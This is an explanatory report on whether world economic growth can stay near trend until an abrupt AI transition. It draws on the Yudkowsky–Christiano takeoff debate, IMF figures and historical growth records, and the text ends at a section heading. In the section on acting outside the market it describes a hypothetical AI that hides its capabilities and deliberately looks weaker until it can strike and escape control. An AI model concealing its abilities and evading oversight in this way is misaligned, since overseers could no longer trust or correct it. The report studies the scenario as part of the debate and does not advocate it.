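# Whether economic growth can stay on trend until a sudden AI transition

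## The claim and how world output is measured

World output, also called gross world product, is the inflation-adjusted value of all the final goods and services the world produces in a year. In most recent years it has grown by about 3 percent. Some researchers expect AI systems one day to do nearly all the work that people now do, and think this will either transform the economy or, if people lose control of the systems, end it. They disagree about how world output will change before then. Growth might speed up for years beforehand, as weaker systems add to production, or it might stay near its usual rate right up to the transition.

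### The exchange of September 2021

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argued for the flat path on 14 September 2021. He was commenting live in a chat channel on "Takeoff Speeds", an essay that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had published on 24 February 2018. In this field, "takeoff" means the transition from AI having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. Christiano joined the channel later that evening, and the transcript of their comments came out that November.

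Christiano's essay described a fast takeoff as growth that accelerates from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without stopping at 30. Yudkowsky replied that this was not what he believed. On his "mainline view", he wrote, "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". In this scenario, the AI then turns the world into paperclips, the field's standard example of a goal with no value to people, and growth never reaches 3,000 percent. More generally, he expected "world GDP to stay on trend up until the world ends abruptly".

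In Yudkowsky's scenario, the transition is a catastrophe that directly follows ordinary growth, so the last year on record is unremarkable. A growth explosion would leave at least one extraordinary year in the statistics. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay ordinary mainly because world output tends to return to its path after a disturbance and because regulation would keep weaker AI out of much of the economy. Christiano thought weaker systems would be hugely valuable before the transition.

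Christiano's essay also gave a criterion for a gradual takeoff, the four-year test, which requires world output to complete a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year. He added that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling, and so on. The test would be trivial if the two periods could overlap, because output that doubles in a single year has normally also doubled over the four years ending with that year. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), a check of the historical record by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, therefore counts a slower doubling only if it ends before the faster one begins.

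The test would also never resolve if a catastrophe killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record a one-year doubling. Yudkowsky was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming the solar system over a few days could count as the latter. He thought the point "massively overdetermined". The two men therefore disagree outright, at least on this test. Yudkowsky did sketch one exception, which he labelled science fiction. In it, somebody uses a very persuasive language model to win over voters in a few rich countries to open borders and new housing, and world output doubles in four years. He added that everyone would still die afterwards.

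Christiano proposed betting that world output would grow 10 percent in some year before the catastrophe, which he thought very likely. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a year of recovery from the pandemic, and to check how much growth varied and what the current rate was, which he recalled as 5 percent. Christiano put the current rate at about 3–4 percent a year, and the highest figure he had found was 5.5 percent, in 2006–07. Yudkowsky conceded that 10 percent growth clearly caused by AI would sound much more like Christiano's forecast coming true than his own, although it was possible under his model. They did not agree on terms in that conversation, and one obstacle was that Yudkowsky's side of such a bet could pay out only at the end of the world.

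### Real growth, nominal growth and the choice of weights

Christiano's number was the better one, but how much better depends on the measure.

Nominal output is measured at the prices of the year in question, so it rises when prices rise even if production does not. Real output is measured at constant prices. In the statistical tables of the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026), world output at market exchange rates rises from $111.6 trillion in 2024 to $118.2 trillion in 2025, a nominal increase of 5.9 percent. Real growth in 2025, also at market exchange rates, was 2.9 percent, and the rest of the increase came from higher prices and changes in exchange rates.

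The pandemic years support Yudkowsky's caution about the bet. On the IMF's figures, nominal output rose by 14.2 percent in 2021, the year he and Christiano were discussing the bet. If the wording had allowed nominal growth to count, a bet on 10 percent growth would have paid out that year for reasons unrelated to AI. Real output grew by 6.5 percent in 2021 after falling by 3.0 percent in 2020, a rise of only 3.3 percent over the two years.

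The remaining choice is how to convert countries' output into dollars so that it can be added together. Market exchange rates undervalue things that aren't traded across borders. A haircut in Delhi, for example, costs a fraction of what a similar one costs in Zurich. Purchasing-power parities are conversion rates that correct for such price differences. World output in 2025 was $210 trillion at these rates, compared with $118 trillion at market exchange rates, and poorer countries made up a larger share of it. Because poorer countries as a group now grow faster than rich ones, giving them more weight raises the world growth rate.

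A rough calculation shows how much the weights matter. In the IMF's October 2026 forecast, as reported in The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), advanced economies grow by 2.1 percent in 2026 and emerging and developing economies by 3.7 percent. If the emerging and developing group gets 60 percent of the weight, world growth is 3.1 percent, which is the IMF's headline figure. With a weight of 40 percent and the same growth in each group, world growth falls to 2.7 percent.

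The IMF's headline figure for world growth uses purchasing-power weights. The edition to use for a like-for-like comparison is the *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026), which forecast headline growth of 3.1 percent for 2026 and growth half a percentage point lower at market exchange rates.

| World growth, percent | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, purchasing-power weights (October 2026) | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
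| Real, purchasing-power weights (April 2026) | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Real, market exchange rates (April 2026) | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Nominal dollars, market exchange rates (April 2026) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 4.4 |

A World Bank commentary, NL4WorldBank's *Global economic resilience masks an uneven growth outlook*, put global growth in 2025 at 2.7 percent, well below the IMF's headline rate for the same year. Anyone who compares a World Bank figure for one year with an IMF headline figure for the next could easily mistake the difference between the two sources for an acceleration in growth.

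The IMF also revises its figures after publishing them. Its headline forecast for 2026 was 3.1 percent in April, 3.0 percent in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) and 3.1 percent again in October. Its figure for 2025 rose from 3.4 to 3.5 percent between April and October, after the year had ended. A change of a tenth or two of a point is therefore weak evidence. AI can also affect total growth even when the total stays steady. IMF economists think that the AI boom is currently offsetting damage from expensive oil and gas, as The Korea Times reports.

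World growth averaged 3.7 percent in 2000–2019 at purchasing-power weights, according to the IMF figure repeated in NCB Capital Markets' *IMF Cuts the Outlook for Global Growth*. Yudkowsky's 5 percent is 1.3 points above that trend, 1.9 points above the October forecast for 2026, and nearly double the April forecast at market exchange rates. I doubt that the slip matters much to his argument, which is about the absence of change and would work as well at 3 percent. But it does matter to anyone who measures growth against his wording, because a rise to 5 percent would match his sentence exactly and still be a large departure from trend.

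### Growth rates and doubling times

Christiano's test is about doublings, while statistical offices publish yearly percentages. Output that grows at a steady yearly rate *g* is (1 + *g*)^*t* times as large after *t* years. Setting this equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives the doubling time:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and *g* is written as a fraction, so 3 percent is 0.03. Conversely, doubling in *T* years requires a yearly growth rate of 2^(1/*T*) − 1.

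| Yearly growth, percent | Doubling time, years | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 27.0 | April forecast for 2026, market exchange rates |
| 3.0 | 23.4 | Christiano's starting point in "Takeoff Speeds" |
| 3.7 | 19.1 | Average for 2000–2019, purchasing-power weights |
| 5.0 | 14.2 | Yudkowsky's figure |
| 9.1 | 8 | Eight-year doubling |
| 18.9 | 4 | Four-year doubling |
| 41.4 | 2 | Two-year doubling |
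| 100 | 1 | One-year doubling |

Doubling world output in eight years requires about three times the present growth rate, and doubling it in four requires about six times, or 18.9 percent a year if growth is steady. Growth of 10, 15, 22 and 30 percent in four successive years would also just double output, and Christiano has in mind something closer to that path than to a sudden jump to 18.9 percent. Four years at 10 percent would raise output by only 46 percent, so Christiano could have won the bet on a 10 percent year and still been wrong about the four-year test.

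### Four readings of the claim

People who repeat Yudkowsky's claim can mean quite different things by it, and evidence against one version may not count against another.

The most literal version of the claim is that the world economy grows 5 percent a year and will continue to do so. Official statistics are enough to reject this for real output. Yudkowsky gave the figure from memory, as something to check, and the error implies nothing about AI.

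A more reasonable interpretation is that growth stays within its ordinary range until the transition. This report calls that "the flat-trend claim". The claim is only as precise as the range, which must be stated in advance, along with a rule for shocks like those of 2020 and 2021. National and world growth records since 1870 help show how wide the range should be and whether earlier technologies pushed growth out of it. The data since 2022 show whether AI has begun to do so. Arithmetic can show how large and fast-growing a single sector must be before it moves the total. Forecasts by economists and survey panels are also relevant, though only as opinions about the future.

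Another prediction is that the four-year test fails, meaning that no four-year doubling of world output comes before the first one-year doubling or, with Yudkowsky's stipulation, before the catastrophe. This is easier to satisfy than the flat-trend claim. It could hold even if world growth rose to 15 percent for four years, which has no modern precedent, because output would grow by only 75 percent. The main historical evidence is the very long record, which mostly favours Christiano. AI Impacts found only two apparent cases in which output doubled without first completing a doubling in four times as long, both before 3000 BC. Growth models in which the growth rate itself rises are also relevant. Current data can't yet settle the question, since growth of 3 percent today is compatible with either outcome.

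Finally, someone might mean that output data give no usable warning. This claim and the claim that output stays on trend can each be true without the other. If growth took off only in the last few months before the transition, output would leave its trend, but the statistics are published with a delay and would come too late to help. Total output might also stay on trend while some part of the data, such as investment in computer chips, rose enough to alert people.

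World output is so large that the total is a poor measure for detecting early signs of an AI transition. An industry that adds $100 billion to a world output of $118 trillion raises it by less than 0.1 percent, which is within the range of an ordinary revision. Yudkowsky allowed in 2021 that heavy spending on AI could add hundreds of billions of dollars a year to world output, but even $500 billion would be a one-time gain of about 0.4 percent. Data on output, investment and productivity since 2022 are the place to look for early signs.

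How much a year of ordinary growth should change a forecaster's mind depends on how close they think the transition is. Yudkowsky expects on-trend growth in every year before the catastrophe, and Christiano also expects it in any year that is still far from the transition. A forecaster who thinks the transition is decades away should therefore learn very little from another year of 3 percent growth.

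## The case for a flat trend before a sudden transition, and the case against

The two men relied mostly on arguments about how AI would reach the economy. Yudkowsky's are scattered through the Yudkowsky and Christiano transcript, but he needs four main premises:

1. World output tends to return to its track after a disturbance.
2. Regulation and slow adoption keep moderately clever AI out of large parts of the economy, including housing, medicine and transport.
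3. AI can cross a threshold, beyond which a small improvement in design makes an enormous difference to what the system can do.
4. A system past that threshold does not need customers or permits, so it need not act through the market.

Stable output and slow adoption would keep growth on trend while AI is weak. If AI then crossed a capability threshold and could act outside the market, a catastrophe could happen without an economic boom first.

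Christiano's case has five premises, most of them from his 2018 essay:

1. Someone will build a slightly weaker system before anyone builds an extremely powerful one, because the weaker one is easier.
2. Developers try to make AI useful, so its usefulness rises smoothly.
3. The prospect of large profits draws investment early, which leaves few cheap, dramatic advances for a latecomer.
4. AI overtakes human work when it is about as fast as humans, not when it is vastly faster.
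5. Some jurisdictions will let people build what others forbid.

A weaker system that comes first matters only if it has a large effect. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argued that such a system would produce growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as an incredibly intelligent AI would. Yudkowsky called this "a massively invalid reasoning step". He accepts that weaker versions come first, perhaps hours earlier, but sees no reason why a system with 95 percent of the technology should have even 10 percent of the impact.

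### Why output might keep to its track

Yudkowsky thinks of world output as a process that absorbs sudden disturbances and stays smooth. The pandemic slump and rebound fit this description, but output could recover from that loss because the factories and workers were still there after the lockdowns. If a new technology makes workers more productive, nothing obvious pulls output back down. The premise that growth stays on trend therefore needs some force that also holds growth back when technology improves.

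Turnover among technologies might help keep growth on trend. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how each technology grows slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. Personal computers drove the technology industry's growth in the 1990s, and smartphones and online retail drove it later. The industry can therefore grow steadily even though none of its products does. AI might be the next such technology, in which case it would keep world growth near 3 percent when growth would otherwise have slowed.

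Christiano answers that the growth trend itself curves upward. He treats AI as one more step in an acceleration that began long ago, so output that stayed on its very long-run trend would depart from its recent one. We have to use historical growth records to decide between these two descriptions of the trend.

### Regulation and slow adoption

Yudkowsky's main candidate for what holds growth back is regulation. He thinks rich countries already know how to raise output enormously, by opening their borders and building houses, but forbid both. An AI that built houses would face the same laws. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, he said, but then spend years getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. Flawless machine translation would remove one obstacle to hiring and trading across borders but leave the legal ones in place. He even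 suggested that the company that ends the world could use the same technology to make a true self-driving car, but that the world would end a few years before regulators approved it.

Christiano replied that factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and everything that goes into a data centre face fewer such obstacles. He granted that some jurisdictions might refuse to build, but thought it improbable that the whole world would. Yudkowsky answered that developed countries all reject open borders and make the same regulatory mistakes "with an almost perfect precision".

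This answer is weaker than it looks. Emerging and developing economies account for roughly 60 percent of world output at purchasing-power rates, and agreement among rich countries about immigration does not imply that India or Indonesia will turn down cheaper factories. World growth could also rise sharply without every country adopting AI. Suppose that countries producing a fifth of world output adopt AI freely and grow by 20 percent in a year while the rest grow by 3 percent. World growth would be 6.4 percent, higher than any rate Christiano found in his quick search. To meet the four-year test, world output would have to double in four years, which would require the adopting countries to grow by about 53 percent a year if the rest stayed at 3 percent.

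Christiano also thought that AI could become a large part of the economy without every industry adopting it. He estimated that Google made up about 1 percent of the American economy in 2021, and in his scenario Google and its peers reach 10 to 20 percent. He expected annual spending on AI research to rise from about $10 billion then into the trillions, mostly in the hope of future profit, and thought AI revenues would probably be in the trillions too. Yudkowsky said that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. But he allowed for big jumps in income in lightly regulated businesses such as coding tools and AI companions, and imagined AI companions becoming a hundred-billion-dollar industry.

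Christiano expected AI to pass through a stage of intermediate deployment speed, because AI in 2021 was slow to deploy and very powerful AI would be fast. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a recent blog post, is less optimistic. It describes the obstacles to deployment as structural and argues that building models faster does not remove them.

Slow deployment would help Yudkowsky explain flat growth, but it might also slow the AI itself. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research will not rapidly produce superhuman ability in other fields, because models need deployment and real-world data to improve there. If Reed is right, keeping AI out of hospitals and factories also keeps it from becoming very good at medicine and manufacturing. Yudkowsky's account requires the obstacles to deployment to limit output without limiting dangerous capabilities,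 which is possible only if a laboratory can develop those capabilities with little deployment or real-world data.

### Thresholds and the speed of self-improvement

Yudkowsky uses the nuclear chain reaction as his model for a threshold. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, so a reaction that starts with *N* fissions has *N* × *k*^*n* after *n* generations. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and runs away if *k* is above 1, so a tiny change in the reactor can turn one outcome into the other. After 10,000 generations, a reaction with *k* = 0.999 shrinks to about 0.005 percent of its starting level, while one with *k* = 1.001 grows about 22,000-fold.

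Yudkowsky thinks self-improving AI could behave in the same way. Below a threshold, an AI would help its developers a little, and each improvement would lead to less than one further improvement, while above the threshold each would lead to more than one. Christiano had written that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement would come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought the interval between the two might be a month or an hour.

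The pile analogy gives Yudkowsky less support on speed. As *k* rises from 0.999 to 1.001, growth per generation moves only from −0.1 percent to +0.1 percent, and at 1.001 the reaction needs 693 generations to double. This is still fast in a pile, where a generation lasts a fraction of a second. For AI, a generation is the time it takes to design and train a better system. At three months each, 693 generations would take 173 years. An abrupt takeoff therefore requires either a leap well past the threshold or very short generations. Yudkowsky argues for both, saying that a working design might run on 100 times as much hardware and that some of its thinking might run 10,000 times as fast as a person's. His case for an abrupt takeoff depends on these claims about AI, and the nuclear analogy adds little to them.

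Alexander was also unsure what the analogy meant. He pointed out that any AI that can keep improving itself is past the threshold in some sense, and so is an immortal human who can edit their own brain. The pace depends on whether added intelligence speeds up discovery more than running out of easy discoveries slows it down. A newer essay, Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI is already transforming research and engineering jobs but concludes that self-improvement does not lead to a fast takeoff.

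Christiano started from the pace of human research and argued that if AI's contribution grows smoothly, it will catch up with the human contribution while the two are improving at similar speeds. He saw no reason why AI should overtake people only once its capability doubles every ten seconds, when it could already have done so while doubling about once a year.

His version is still fast. He thought that once AI had doubled the speed of AI research as a whole, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals keep halving, they add up to 12 months. A four-year doubling of world output would have to be well under way before this last phase, unless the time it takes to build physical things delayed the effects. Tom Davidson, a later gradualist, also expects a short transition. Astral Codex Ten reports that he estimates about three years from AI that can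 do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them.

In another version of the threshold argument, progress is smooth but nobody knows where the important point lies. Astral Codex Ten describes an online discussion of the GPT language models in which this argument came up. One commenter, Matthew Barnett, showed that the models had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Another, Gwern, replied that nobody can tell from a perplexity score which abilities a model will have when it reaches that score. Yudkowsky agreed. He said the trend might stay smooth all the way to the catastrophe, but people would need to have watched the same thing happen on other planets to tell from the trend where the danger lies.

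Intercontinental missiles brought a sudden jump that people could have predicted by following the speeds of rockets. The first successful test, in 1957, cut the minimum time for sending a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that a missile that coasts most of the way must reach a certain speed to cross an ocean at all. For AI, no one can calculate the equivalent threshold. Christiano responded by offering predictions about measures that people care about, such as jobs and revenue, and asking Yudkowsky for a better measure if he disliked those.

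### Acting outside the market

World output can stay flat before a catastrophe only if whatever causes the catastrophe produces little of economic value beforehand. Yudkowsky gave two reasons to expect this. An AI that can hide only 95 percent of what it is doing has good reason to do nothing suspicious until it can hide everything and is free to strike. Developers may also hold back, because showing off a half-finished capability would attract attention without yet letting them prevent a disaster. Alexander illustrated the first reason with an AI whose intelligence doubles every six months and that needs two more doublings to build a decisive weapon. Its best plan is to wait a year and look less capable than it is, which would also make growth lower than it could have been.

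Christiano does not dispute that such a system could act without a market, but he argues that it would not be the first to try. If one AI can improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, an AI built years earlier could have done so in a month and would already have changed the world. Investors would also have a financial reason to build the earlier AI. Someone who could fund a world-conquering AI today could probably have paid half as much six months ago for one that was merely transformative, and earned six months of enormous profits.

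Yudkowsky replied that this assumes people can control the earlier system. He thinks any AI strong enough to transform the world quickly, despite bureaucratic resistance, is strong enough to escape human control. Developers might well make money from a superhuman translator for six months, but that would neither double world output nor prevent the catastrophe.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about where the investment would go. Christiano expected so much money and talent in every promising line of AI research that nobody could easily jump ahead. Yudkowsky thought that inventors often succeed in a neglected part of a well-funded field, and that someone might spend $1 billion on the decisive approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. Christiano accepted that the speed of investment matters, and said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if cumulative research spending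 rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. He also thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused for a long time to use AI in AI research and then changed their minds.

### Technical jumps and economic jumps

Yudkowsky supported his case with examples of sudden progress. Christiano's prediction is about economic value, so these examples count against it only if economic value jumped, not just some technical measure.

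According to Yudkowsky, the first nuclear pile, at the University of Chicago, went from almost critical to critical within about an hour. Grace compares explosives by the amount of TNT needed to do the same job. On this scale, chemical explosives improved from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. But AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar, although its evidence on cost is weak.

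The bomb is nevertheless the best precedent for Yudkowsky's fourth premise, because it destroyed two cities before there was any boom in nuclear products. Christiano calls nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his general rule. Grace suggests several reasons for the jump, including a new source of energy, a chain reaction with a threshold, and the fact that scientists understood the possibility only when it was already worth a giant project. That last condition hardly applies to AI, which companies and governments have been pursuing for years.

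The Wright Flyer first flew in 1903, but it was no faster than existing transport. Its top speed was about 30 miles an hour, which ocean liners averaged on their record crossings by 1909. Early planes could cover only hundreds of feet, and none crossed the Atlantic without stopping until 1919, when one did so at about four times the speed of the best liners. Transatlantic speed jumped because planes had been getting faster for 16 years before they had the range to compete. The economic effects on passengers and airlines came later still.

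Yudkowsky's example from AI is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. A team of about 15 people, using Google's specialised chips, far surpassed earlier programs without much new technology. In a follow-up conversation with Yudkowsky and Cotra, Christiano said that such rapid progress was possible because people had previously invested extremely little in Go. He estimated that the jump equalled a few years of normal progress, the kind of jump that happens when a large laboratory takes over from individual programmers. Chess programs had attracted more attention, and for the period from 1984 to 2018 AI Impacts found no jump in their ratings equal to more than ten years of normal progress. AlphaGo had no noticeable effect on economic output, since playing Go well is worth very little money.

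Yudkowsky relies most on the comparison between chimpanzees and humans, who have similar brains and few genetic differences, though only humans build nuclear plants. He infers that a small change in design can sometimes produce a very wide range of abilities. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so large gains may have been available but unused, whereas AI developers constantly look for such gains. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products for years but forgets to hire salespeople, then sells millions as soon as it hires some.

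The reply depends on two claims that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* separates. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for culture all along. The second is that developers will keep pursuing whatever makes their AIs more capable. The second claim is plausible for anything that sells, but developers can still overlook a change whose value they don't foresee.

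The implications of the human case for economic growth depend on the timescale used. Humans transformed the planet very quickly by evolutionary standards, but it took them many thousands of years. Alexander scaled the roughly 7 million years between chimpanzees and humans to the much shorter history of AI and got about one year, though he called the comparison forced.

Bitcoin seems a more relevant example, because its success is financial. Yudkowsky noted that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had 95 percent of the ideas and 10 percent of the transactions. But Bitcoin too was small at first, and it took more than a decade to reach a value of about a trillion dollars. Most of that value comes from a rise in an asset's price, which is not production and so does not count towards world output. Yudkowsky himself said the boom had little effect on housing or steel. Bitcoin supports his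 view of regulation better than his view of thresholds, since it grew by escaping rules that had stopped earlier forms of digital money.

None of the five cases shows a technology abruptly raising total output. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's view, since he does not expect AI to raise output before the end. But it weakens the examples as replies to Christiano, because a technology that starts abruptly and then takes ten or twenty years to spread would leave plenty of time for growth to accelerate.

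### How common technological jumps are

Individual examples are easy to cherry-pick, so AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. It measured each jump by how many years early it came, given the previous rate of progress. Suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 units a year, and five years later a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the previous rate, so the invention arrived 95 years early.

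Twenty of the 38 trends contained at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 contained one of at least a hundred. The researchers counted 88 jumps from 63 events. Many of the trends were too noisy or too short for a departure from them to be very meaningful, and only ten events produced a jump of a century or more that clearly broke with the past. Twelve trends, or 32 percent, had at least one such break.

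The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 32 percent is closer to an upper limit than to an average for technology. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24 percent. Its author supposes that only a third of these would count as large and clear under stricter rules, which would lower the share to 8 percent.

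The kind of measure made a great difference:

| Type of measure | Trends | With a jump of 10+ years | With a jump of 100+ years | Total jumps of 10+ years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products, such as the size of ships | 16 | 13 | 11 | 73 |
| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Performance of products, such as cotton cleaned per worker | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All others, including whole industries and value for money | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

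Jumps were common in features such as size and height, and rare in measures of how well a product does its main job. This favours Christiano's view, because developers and customers care most about overall performance. However, the groups are small, and the results depend on which trend the researchers treated as normal. Two measures of the size of Royal Navy ships account for 17 of the 88 jumps, and all 17 disappear if the expected trend is a curve that gets steeper over time.

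Grace also noticed that 15 of the trends changed speed sharply at some point, and that in 14 of them a change of speed coincided with a jump. She says this is a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a sudden advance in AI would be more likely to start a period of faster progress than to be an isolated jump.

### What each side conceded

Neither man was as certain as his best-known statements suggest. Yudkowsky allowed for 10 percent growth in a scenario where researchers made little progress towards general intelligence for a long time while ordinary machine learning spread into many industries. He could imagine, though he thought it less likely, that the dangerous system would come from a crowded and profitable field.

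In comments after the debate, Christiano gave about a 30 percent chance that growth would fail his test, with the one-year doubling coming first. He gave perhaps 10 to 20 percent to the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky imagines. He gave similar probabilities to other unusual futures, including one with no growth explosion at all, so the remaining 70 percent is not all for passing the test. He had first described a failure as faster than any plausible historical precedent, but withdrew that after a commenter pointed him to the ancient cases that AI Impacts had found.

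Near the end of their conversation, Christiano said he had mainly learned that Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to come out of nowhere with an AI that earned a fortune, even if someone could come out of nowhere with one that ended the world. He understood the reason to be that regulation and general sluggishness would block the fortune. Yudkowsky agreed and added the threshold as a further reason. Christiano called the threshold the real disagreement and said he did not believe in it at all.

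How quickly AI is adopted and whether it becomes powerful suddenly at some threshold are separate questions, and world output mostly reflects adoption. If AI improves gradually but firms and regulators are slow to use it, growth can stay on trend for years even though there is no threshold. If there is a threshold but weaker systems are easy to sell, growth could climb to 10 percent and the catastrophe could come during the boom. Growth rates are therefore poor evidence about whether AI will become powerful suddenly.

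The flat-trend claim depends on the length of the interval between broadly useful AI and the catastrophe. Yudkowsky imagined a defender of Christiano's view allowing one year for the whole economy to adopt such an AI and four more for output to double, and he asked why nobody would build something more dangerous in those five years. If the interval is six months, output has little time to respond, whatever the regulations. If it is ten years, the claim requires nearly every large economy to keep turning down profitable uses of AI throughout, and Yudkowsky's examples from housing and medicine do not make that likely.

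## National and world growth since 1870

Yudkowsky's premise that output returns to its trend fits the United States better than almost any other economy. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870. It fell sharply in the Great Depression, rebounded during the Second World War and then stayed close to its earlier trend.

The same 150 years brought electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who concludes that none of these inventions appears to have changed the long-run growth rate. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, and someone who had foreseen this in 1970 might well have predicted an economic boom.

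This record fits Alexander's picture, in which each new technology takes over from the last and keeps growth going. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, considers it possible that AI will only continue this pattern. But he also thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed growth up beyond the historical 2 percent.

Choosing the United States makes the record look smoother. Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that growth was less steady in England and in Western Europe as a whole. In 1870 Britain was richer per person than the United States, so an observer at the time would probably have chosen Britain to represent the frontier.

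An economy can return to its old growth rate without returning to its old path of output. After the financial crisis of 2008, American growth resumed, but output per person did not catch up to its pre-crisis path. The premise that growth stays on trend requires only that the growth rate recover.

### More researchers, the same growth

Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, imagined an economist in 1929 who draws a straight line through the logarithm of American output per person since 1880 and extends it to 1987. The forecast for 1987 is only about 5 percent too high, despite the Depression and a world war in between. Growth averaged 1.81 percent a year before 1929 and 1.75 percent afterwards. Deviations from average growth also faded quickly, with about a quarter of one year's deviation carrying over into the next, on Jones's estimate.

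He used this stability to test a group of growth theories that were then new. In simplified form, they held that

growth rate of productivity = δ × number of researchers

where δ is a constant. If the number of researchers doubles, productivity should grow twice as fast from then on. The number of American scientists and engineers in research and development rose from less than 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s, so productivity growth should have risen about fivefold. It showed no upward trend. In Japan the number of researchers more than tripled between 1965 and 1987 while productivity growth fell. Treating the large research nations as a single economy does not rescue the theories, because the number of researchers rose in all of them.

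This is a strong reason not to assume that more research, by people or by AI, must mean faster growth. But the fivefold rise in research effort in Jones's data took nearly four decades, which is only about 4 percent a year. If AI systems multiplied research effort tenfold in a few years, the economy would be well outside the range of those data.

Jones found something similar for investment. When a rich country permanently raised the share of output it invested by one percentage point, output per person ended up about 1 percent higher. Nearly all of the gain came within six years, and growth then returned to its previous rate. A surge of spending on machines can therefore raise growth for a while without changing the trend.

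His estimates are less precise than the straight line makes them look. Average growth in 1950–1987 was only 0.1 percentage points higher than in 1880–1929, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.69 to +1.88 points. Yearly growth varied so much, especially before 1950, that a century of data can't rule out a near-doubling of the underlying rate.

### The world economy and the post-war boom

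World output has grown much less steadily. The table's figures up to 2001 come from *The World Economy: Historical Statistics* (2003) by Angus Maddison, who assembled the standard long-run estimates. The last row combines the IMF's output figure with United Nations population data. Maddison and the IMF both use purchasing-power rates, but Maddison's fixed 1990 prices give less weight to China's recent growth than the IMF's method does.

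| Period | World output, percent a year | Population | Output per person | Doubling time, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 33.4 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 38.9 |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 14.5 |
| 1973–2001 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 23.4 |
| 2000–2019 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 19.1 |

The world's economic growth rate more than doubled after 1950, then fell by nearly two percentage points after 1973. Anyone who says that growth will "stay on trend" therefore has to specify which period's trend they mean.

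The closest precedent for a world economy that grows at Yudkowsky's 5 percent a year is the period from 1950 to 1973, when world output tripled. Output per person grew at a fairly ordinary 2.5 percent a year in the United States, about 4 percent in Western Europe and about 8 percent in Japan.

Jones found statistically significant jumps in average growth after the Second World War in Australia, Austria, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. The war had badly damaged all of these countries except Australia. One explanation is that factories and equipment were so scarce that adding more raised output by an unusual amount. American aid under the Marshall Plan helped pay for them in Europe. These countries could also adopt methods that American firms already used. Workers moved from farms to factories, governments lowered barriers to trade, oil was cheap, and the world's population was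 growing faster than ever before.

The boom ended partly because Western Europe and Japan had rebuilt their industries by the early 1970s and had fewer American methods left to copy. The post-war system of fixed exchange rates also broke down between 1971 and 1973, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973–74. The end of this catch-up cannot explain why productivity growth slowed in the United States too. Economists still disagree about how much each cause contributed.

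World growth can rise by three percentage points and stay there for a generation without any machine that replaces human thought, so a return to 5 percent growth would be weak evidence of an AI transition. Even during this boom, the fastest quarter-century on record, world output never came close to doubling in eight years, let alone four.

Growth in individual years varies more than the averages in the table. From 2000 to 2019, the IMF's figures for world growth range from about zero in 2009 to 5.5 percent in 2007, with a standard deviation of roughly 1.3 points. Growth averaged about 5 percent from 2003 to 2007, largely because China and other emerging economies were booming. The World Bank puts world growth at about 6.5 percent in both 1964 and 1973, and growth in the 2021 rebound was similar.

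These numbers can help set the range in the flat-trend claim. Growth of 6 percent in a single year is unusual but has happened several times. Since 1870, growth has never reached 10 percent in a year or averaged above 7 percent over five years. With a range as narrow as 2 to 4 percent, the China boom would count as a break in trend.

### Population, catch-up and the frontier

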